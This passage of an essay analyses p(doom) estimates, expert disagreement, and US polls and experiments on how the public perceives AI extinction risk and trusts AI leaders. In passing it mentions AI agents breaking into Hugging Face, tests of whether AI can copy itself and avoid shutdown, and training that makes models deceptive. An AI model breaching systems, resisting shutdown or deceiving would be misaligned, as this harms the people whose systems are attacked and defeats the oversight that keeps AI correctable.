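| Median | 5% | "Typical expert puts AI catastrophe at one in twenty" |
| Geometric mean | 3.4% | "Experts put risk of AI catastrophe at about 3%" |
| Range | 0.1% to 90% | "Experts have no idea whether AI will destroy us" |

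The pessimist alone contributes 85% of the mean, which would be 4% without her. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the five estimates multiplied together, so it is sensitive to very low answers. If the most optimistic expert said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the mean would still be 21.2%, but the geometric mean would fall to 1.4%. If he said zero, as the investor Marc Andreessen does, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the others said. The median would stay at 5% with either of these answers, though it would change if the pessimist were left out. The median is usually the best choice for a news report, because most readers who see "experts say" probably imagine a typical expert.

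Even the median can mislead when people compare surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for AI Impacts in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the 1,321 who answered the basic extinction question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In the 2024 round, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. A headline could say that researchers' estimates had doubled, based on the median, or that they had hardly changed, based on the mean.

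The doubling also depends on a small number of answers. In 2024, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If about 20 of those who did had said 5% instead, the median across the three versions would have dropped below 10%. It might have dropped to 5%, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers.

Sometimes a report leaves out one group entirely. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gave the tournament's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century as near 3%. That matches the AI experts' median, but the article omits the superforecasters' median, which was about an eighth of that.

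Shendruk thinks no summary helps, because combining the answers is "just turning a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". That seems too strong if each expert knows something the others don't, since averaging then cancels out some of their individual mistakes. But averaging can't remove a mistake they all share, perhaps from reading the same papers.

### A roomful of cardiologists

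According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction range from 0% to 99% and beyond. The essay treats this spread as a reason to doubt the forecasters. It compares them to a roomful of cardiologists with the same training, looking at the same scans, who put a patient's chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. We would wonder what was wrong with the doctors rather than conclude that reasonable doctors differ on a hard case.

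Cardiologists eventually find out what happens to their patients, so those who are often wrong have a chance to improve. The essay contrasts p(doom) with a child death rate that John Graunt, a London merchant, calculated from parish records in 1662. The next year's records could have corrected his figure. If one person puts the probability of human extinction from AI at 95% and another puts it at 50%, each can hold consistent beliefs, and the essay argues that no observation could settle which of them is right.

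An outsider might conclude more simply from AI Impacts' quartiles that there is nothing to trust, because people who know little about a subject can usually trust experts who agree, and these experts don't.

AI Impacts' other results give this view some support. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the 50% date was 2098. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap is strange. Portfolio reported that AI Impacts can't fully explain it. If a change of wording can move a forecast by half a century, the same researchers' estimates of extinction may not be very stable either.

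But the comparison with cardiologists is somewhat unfair. Andreessen isn't an AI researcher, and when 1,489 people answer a question, a few will nearly always say something close to 0% or 100%. The middle half of answers from AI Impacts' respondents ranged from 1% to 25%. That is still a factor of 25, and I doubt many patients would accept that much disagreement from their doctors.

 

Experts can know a lot about a subject without being able to forecast its most extreme outcome. The essay accepts that AI safety researchers make claims that experiments can refute, such as that a certain training method will make a model deceptive. Two researchers could agree about the result of every such experiment and still put the probability of extinction at 1% and 50%, because nobody has a theory that connects the experiments to extinction.

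The 14 nuclear experts in the tournament also disagreed widely, giving probabilities of extinction from nuclear war that differed by factors of hundreds or more, though estimates for AI tended to be somewhat more spread out. Few people would conclude from this that nobody understands nuclear weapons. Such disagreement is a good reason not to rely on any one person's p(doom), but it gives little reason to dismiss what that person says about how AI systems behave. The Cosmos Institute essay doesn't dismiss such claims either, and says that AI risk deserves attention.

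### What the experts disagree about

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the questions, since AI Impacts counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, while the tournament counted only extinction. Those differences don't explain why people disagree within a single study, although respondents may have interpreted "severe disempowerment" differently.

Ignorance of the other side's arguments doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. The journalist Dylan Matthews pointed out that if participants had disagreed for lack of information, the 2023 study would have changed their minds more, because it exposed them to so many opposing arguments.

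Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the gap to different expectations about four things:

- how long it will take before AI far surpasses people in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

These are substantive disagreements, and researchers can gather evidence on at least some of them. But the evidence may not bring the two groups together soon. One of the best tests the participants found was whether METR would conclude by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups by only about 5%.

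The groups were much closer when the question covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this as one of the study's most thought-provoking results. It makes the sceptics look less complacent, but the original disagreement still matters. If the danger is centuries away, governments have plenty of time to prepare, and there is little reason to pause AI development now.

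An outsider can't settle the disagreement by trusting the group with the better record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared experts' and superforecasters' forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found that the two groups performed about equally well overall.

Policymakers may not need to choose between the experts' estimates for every decision. Even the sceptics' 0.1% amounts to 8 million expected deaths, which would easily justify security tests and better monitoring. It might not justify halting AI development, but a halt could look sensible at 25%.

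The Cosmos Institute essay suggests how governments can act without agreeing on the probability of AI catastrophe. They prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one. For AI, they can fund several approaches at once, start with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and decide in advance which observable harms would trigger stronger ones.

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey also agreed more than the range of their answers suggests. About three-quarters gave extinction or severe disempowerment a probability of at least 1%, and about three-quarters gave it less than 25%. Most therefore think it is unlikely but well worth worrying about. Similarly, a Bloomberg article relayed by Insider.gr said the best answer to whether AI will kill us all is that nobody knows, and the second-best is "probably not", though the odds are still worryingly high.

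### How audiences react to experts who disagree

In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020), Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice separated disagreement between experts from other kinds of uncertainty, such as an error range around a measurement or a gap in what scientists know. In the experiments they reviewed, disagreement tended to have negative effects on audiences, whereas error ranges and similar technical uncertainty mostly had positive effects or none. This fits the finding of van der Bles and colleagues that a numerical range barely changes trust in the source.

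Two researchers who put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% and 30% may both lose some credibility, even though one who says "10% to 30%" may lose very little. Michael Smithson tested a comparison much like this in *Conflict Aversion* (1999). People preferred two sources who gave the same vague message to two who contradicted each other, even when both pairs conveyed equivalent information. They also considered the contradictory sources less credible.

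How much credibility experts lose by disagreeing probably depends on why people think they disagree. *Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (2017), by Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues, examined explanations including incompetence, bias, and the complexity and randomness of the world. People have a reason to trust the experts less if they blame incompetence or bias, but not if they blame the world's complexity, because capable and honest people would disagree about a complicated world too.

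All of these explanations are easy to apply to AI. The cardiologists comparison suggests incompetence, and President Trump's talk of a conspiracy suggests dishonesty. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of the people Palisade interviewed, encourages viewers to be suspicious because an AI company pays her. A speaker who wants people to attribute the disagreement to the difficulty of the question could explain what the experts disagree about, for example by saying, "Most of us think AI probably won't kill everyone, but we disagree about how soon it will surpass us and whether governments will respond in time."

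These studies dealt with other subjects, so it is uncertain how well such an explanation would work for AI. Hiding the disagreement is also risky. A campaigner who says that "experts put the risk at 10%" sounds more authoritative, but loses that advantage once an opponent quotes the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

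## What polls show about belief in the risk and trust in those who warn of it

In the three weeks after Hubinger gave his estimate, at least four polls asked Americans how dangerous they thought AI was. Most people took the danger seriously, and most also had little trust in the leaders of AI companies. So if the warnings damaged anyone's reputation, that didn't lead the public to dismiss the risk.

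### Four polls in September 2026

The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, which news reports rounded up to "about two-thirds". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. Its headline goes further than the poll, since people can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

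Journalists also differed on what the 17% believed. Landymore wrote that they were almost certain AI "could" destroy humanity, while The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) said they believed it "will almost certainly" do so. Reports of Hubinger's post contained the same confusion.

CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* covers a survey for The Economist from 18 to 21 September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September.

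| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
| CBS News and YouGov, 16–18 September | Are you worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most are |
| The Economist and YouGov, 18–21 September | How serious are the risks of AI? | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans |
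| Quinnipiac, 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |

The questions in the table are paraphrases. In Quinnipiac's report, the concern is that future systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which is easy to agree with. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about it, and so could someone who puts it at 50%. Quinnipiac's 73% therefore shows that most people don't dismiss the danger, but it doesn't measure how likely they think it is.

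Answers about policy depended heavily on the options offered. In Politico's poll, 48% said that AI was already "good enough" and that companies should pause development, 31% said development should continue because of its benefits, and 22% didn't know. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Politico's poll had no option to slow down, and many people who wanted that may have chosen the pause.

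### Whether fear grew as p(doom) spread

Pollsters need to ask the same question for years to find out whether public fear has grown. Our World in Data's *Data update* notes that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI is rare, and most of it covers jobs or daily life.

YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In 2023, 46% were concerned, according to *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. When YouGov questioned 1,110 adults between 27 November and 3 December 2024, 36% were very or somewhat concerned, MarketingProfs reported. The ten-point drop is probably too large to be chance. It happened while p(doom) was moving from online forums into the press, so the spread of the term evidently didn't make the public as a whole more afraid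 in those years.

By September 2026 concern had risen again, but only on one side of politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the two ends of the spectrum:

| | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity | 45% | 44% |

(Both 2023 figures are below the overall 46%, so either moderates were more worried than both groups or the figures come from different surveys.)

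If hearing estimates like Hinton's were enough to make people more afraid, conservatives should have become more worried too. They may have heard fewer of these estimates or been less inclined to believe them. But attitudes to AI in general have followed a similar pattern. Since 2021 Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) has tracked the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life:

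| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

The large rise came between 2022 and 2023, when millions of people first tried ChatGPT and Hinton and Bengio began to warn of disaster. A poll can't separate the effects of these events. Since then the overall figure has barely moved, because Democrats became more concerned while Republicans became less so. Most of the change was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in June 2026, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points.

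Expectations about jobs shifted in much the same way. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs rose from 58% to 75%, while the share of Republicans went from 70% to 68%. Liberals therefore seem to have turned against AI in general, and their greater fear of extinction may be part of that. Pew's latest survey was in June, so this shift was well under way before Coxon or Hubinger came to public attention.

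In a separate survey in early 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. People could have had nuclear weapons in mind, so the figure doesn't show that fear of AI had risen again from its low of 36%. Quinnipiac's question was worded much more mildly than YouGov's, so its 73% isn't evidence that fear has doubled since 2024.

### Whether September changed anything

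The clearest comparison across September comes from Quinnipiac, which asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In the poll released on 30 September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, which Quinnipiac says had changed little since its poll of 30 March. In those six months OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Coxon resigned, Hubinger gave his estimate and Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, but these events seem to have had little effect on the overall answer.

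People may fear superintelligence and still find a chatbot useful, so concern about the dangers of AI may have risen even though expectations for daily life stayed the same. YouGov described American concerns as "rising quickly" in its survey of 18 to 21 September, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described a similar trend in Britain after a week of warnings.

Americans can change their minds about one aspect of AI while their overall outlook on it stays about the same. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,241 people in February or March 2026 and again in June or July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 48.9% to 60.6%, but the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years went from 41.9% to 39.5%, a difference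 small enough to be chance.

Even if every measure of fear had jumped in September, a pollster couldn't have attributed the jump to Hubinger's number, because so much else about AI was in the news. CBS News found that people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it, so bad news about employment could also raise the number of people who say they fear AI in general.

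A poll comparing people who had heard Hubinger's estimate with people who hadn't would not show whether the estimate affected their views, because worried people read more about AI. In the 2024 YouGov survey, 49% of respondents who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending humanity, compared with 36% of the whole sample. These respondents were more likely than most to have come across p(doom), and many evidently still thought AI was dangerous. But some of them may have studied the subject because they were already afraid.

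### Sincere, and not trusted

Politico's poll also asked whether AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it. About half of respondents thought they do, while 26% thought such statements were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. About a quarter chose neither answer. About twice as many people thought the leaders were sincere as thought they were marketing, although David Sacks and others had spent about a year accusing Anthropic of spreading fear for profit.

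Quinnipiac asked a broader question, about trust in the leaders of AI companies, and the answers were dismal:

| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| A lot | 3% |
| Some | 21% |
| Not so much | 29% |
| None at all | 45% |

These results are consistent if people distinguish sincerity from trustworthiness. Only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents had at least some trust in the leaders, while about half of Politico's thought the leaders' warnings were sincere. If both samples represent the country, at least a quarter of Americans think the leaders believe their own warnings but don't trust them much. That is a reasonable position, because a person who keeps building a product he says might kill everyone can be honest and still not be someone you would put in charge.

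Many people distrust the leaders of AI companies and still believe that AI is dangerous. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in those leaders. The two groups add up to 147%, so at least 47% of respondents gave both answers. For some of them, the distrust may be a reason for the fear, since a dangerous technology is more frightening if you don't trust the people who run it. CBS News found that people tend not to expect AI companies to manage the technology responsibly on their own.

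Neither question measures whether the public thinks the leaders are competent to judge the risk. Politico's respondents could call the warnings sincere or marketing, but someone who thinks Dario Amodei is sincere and wildly exaggerating would probably have chosen "sincere". Jake Gold complained that Hubinger, by giving his number, implied expertise and evidence he lacked. A person could agree with Gold and still be counted among the half who think the warnings are sincere.

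Both questions are also about leaders. Hubinger heads a research team, and Coxon was a researcher who had given up his shares. Neither question covers AI safety researchers as a group, or academics and independent scientists with no stake in an AI company. The public may trust some of these people much more than it trusts chief executives. Quinnipiac's 74% therefore does not measure the field's credibility, although the public may well distrust researchers employed by these companies too.

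President Trump's opinion seems to have had a limited effect on his supporters. In a post on 14 September, in the middle of Politico's fieldwork, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Among people who voted for him in 2024, 60% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. The Blaze reports that 17% of each group chose "almost certain". The groups differed most over "significant", which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose. Some Trump voters answered before his post or never saw it, so the poll doesn't test whether he changed their minds.

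### What "almost certain" means to someone answering a poll

If 17% of adults really thought that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, they would presumably behave differently. Some may have meant only that AI is almost certainly capable of it, as Landymore's wording suggests, and others may have been thinking of the distant future. Other polls also suggest that people who choose an alarming answer don't always mean it as a forecast.

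In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adults from 31 March to 2 April, 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society, but only 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. Only 11% expected "very negative" effects on their own lives, the answer that people who expected AI to kill them would surely have chosen. Between 29 May and 3 June, The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters. About a quarter thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, yet only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the results for the magazine, worried that it would take "a crisis" to make voters care more.

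The wording of a question can make the same public look frightened or calm. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in the effective altruism movement, surveyed 2,444 Americans on 14 April 2023, partly to check a recent YouGov poll. Rethink Priorities asked for likelihoods as well as worries:

| Question, 2023 | Answer |
|---|---|
| Are you concerned about AI ending the human race? (YouGov) | 46% are |
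| How likely is AI to cause extinction within ten years? (Rethink Priorities) | 66% "not at all likely" |
| How likely is it within fifty years? (Rethink Priorities) | 46% "not at all likely" |
| What is the most likely cause of human extinction? (Rethink Priorities) | 4% AI, 42% nuclear war |

These answers don't necessarily contradict one another. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that YouGov's question is ambiguous. It could mean "how worried are you, given how likely you think this is?" or "how worried would you be about such an outcome?" Even someone who thinks human extinction is unlikely might answer the second by saying they would be very concerned.

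People seem to be more consistent when they rank dangers. In a later survey of several Western countries, YouGov let people choose three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Depending on the country, 53% to 65% chose nuclear war, and only 9% to 16% chose robots or AI. The order is the same as in the Rethink Priorities poll, though both surveys came before the events of summer 2026.

### From 2% to one in 30 million

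The public's numerical estimates of the risk can change greatly with how the question is asked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, but it fell to 1 in 30 million in a follow-up that asked for odds instead of percentages and gave examples of rare events.

For a population of 8 billion, the first answer works out to 160 million expected deaths and the second to about 270. The public's first answer was about five times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, but its second was more than 100,000 times lower than that median.

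Accounts of the follow-up disagree about whether the 1 in 30 million estimate was for extinction from AI or from any cause. If it was for any cause, it should be compared with the public's original median for total extinction risk, 5%, and the estimate fell by a factor of 1.5 million instead of 600,000.

The cause is unclear because the institute switched from percentages to 1-in-X odds and added examples at the same time. Someone who means "practically never" has to type something like 0.000003 as a percentage, and many people will enter 1 or 2 instead. Tiny probabilities are easy to write as odds. But the examples may have mattered more. A person who has just read that lightning kills 1 in 300,000 people may decide that the end of humanity must be rarer than that, and choose a number in the millions. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need one group that sees the examples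 and answers in percentages, and another that answers in odds without seeing them.

Neither median is the public's real p(doom). Hubinger's 10% is five times the first median and three million times the second, so the same listener could find it slightly pessimistic or absurd, depending on how she had been thinking about the risk a minute earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor have reason to worry about such a listener, but she won't necessarily adopt the speaker's number, and an estimate that changes this easily can go down as well as up.

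Answers in words are steadier, but many people still changed theirs between the two waves of the Annenberg survey, about four months apart. The average expectation of AI's impact on the country hardly moved, but the correlation between individuals' answers in the two waves was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else.

### Testing the message itself

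Unlike a poll, an experiment can show how a message affects what people think. Critics such as Shendruk say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

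The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. People were already much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction. Similarly, in Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents doing so.

This is good evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about ordinary readers. But survey respondents can call every danger serious, while newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Extinction could still take attention from deepfake scams in the press and in parliament, even if readers cared no less about the scams. Hoes and Gilardi also compared different kinds of headline, so their results don't show what adding a probability to a warning would do.

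The consultancy Engagious tested longer messages in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these "dial tests", participants register their reactions moment by moment as they listen. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026.

In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. AI Impacts tested several arguments for AI risk in its own experiment and found the appeal to expert opinion the least effective. For the second round, Engagious removed the three names and told the story of the Hugging Face breach in simple terms. Engagious reported that this had a "sizable persuasive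 effect" and that participants stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

The comparison is weaker than a controlled experiment because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. In the new script, it also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive. Focus groups are also too small to represent the country. Still, the result suggests that campaigners who want to convince conservatives should describe something that has happened rather than rely on a famous executive's fears.

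Most participants had never heard of the breach before their session, and many were horrified by it. Their lack of awareness in mid-August casts some doubt on the idea that the breach had prepared the public for Coxon's warning. But fuller reports came out on 26 August, and the journalists and politicians who shared his thread were much more likely to have read them.

Engagious also found in its first round that participants supported all six policies it described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals in its scripts included government tests of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives accepted these specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. Quinnipiac found similarly broad support: 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. That is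 13 points more than the share concerned about human survival, so some people who aren't worried about extinction must still want the standards.
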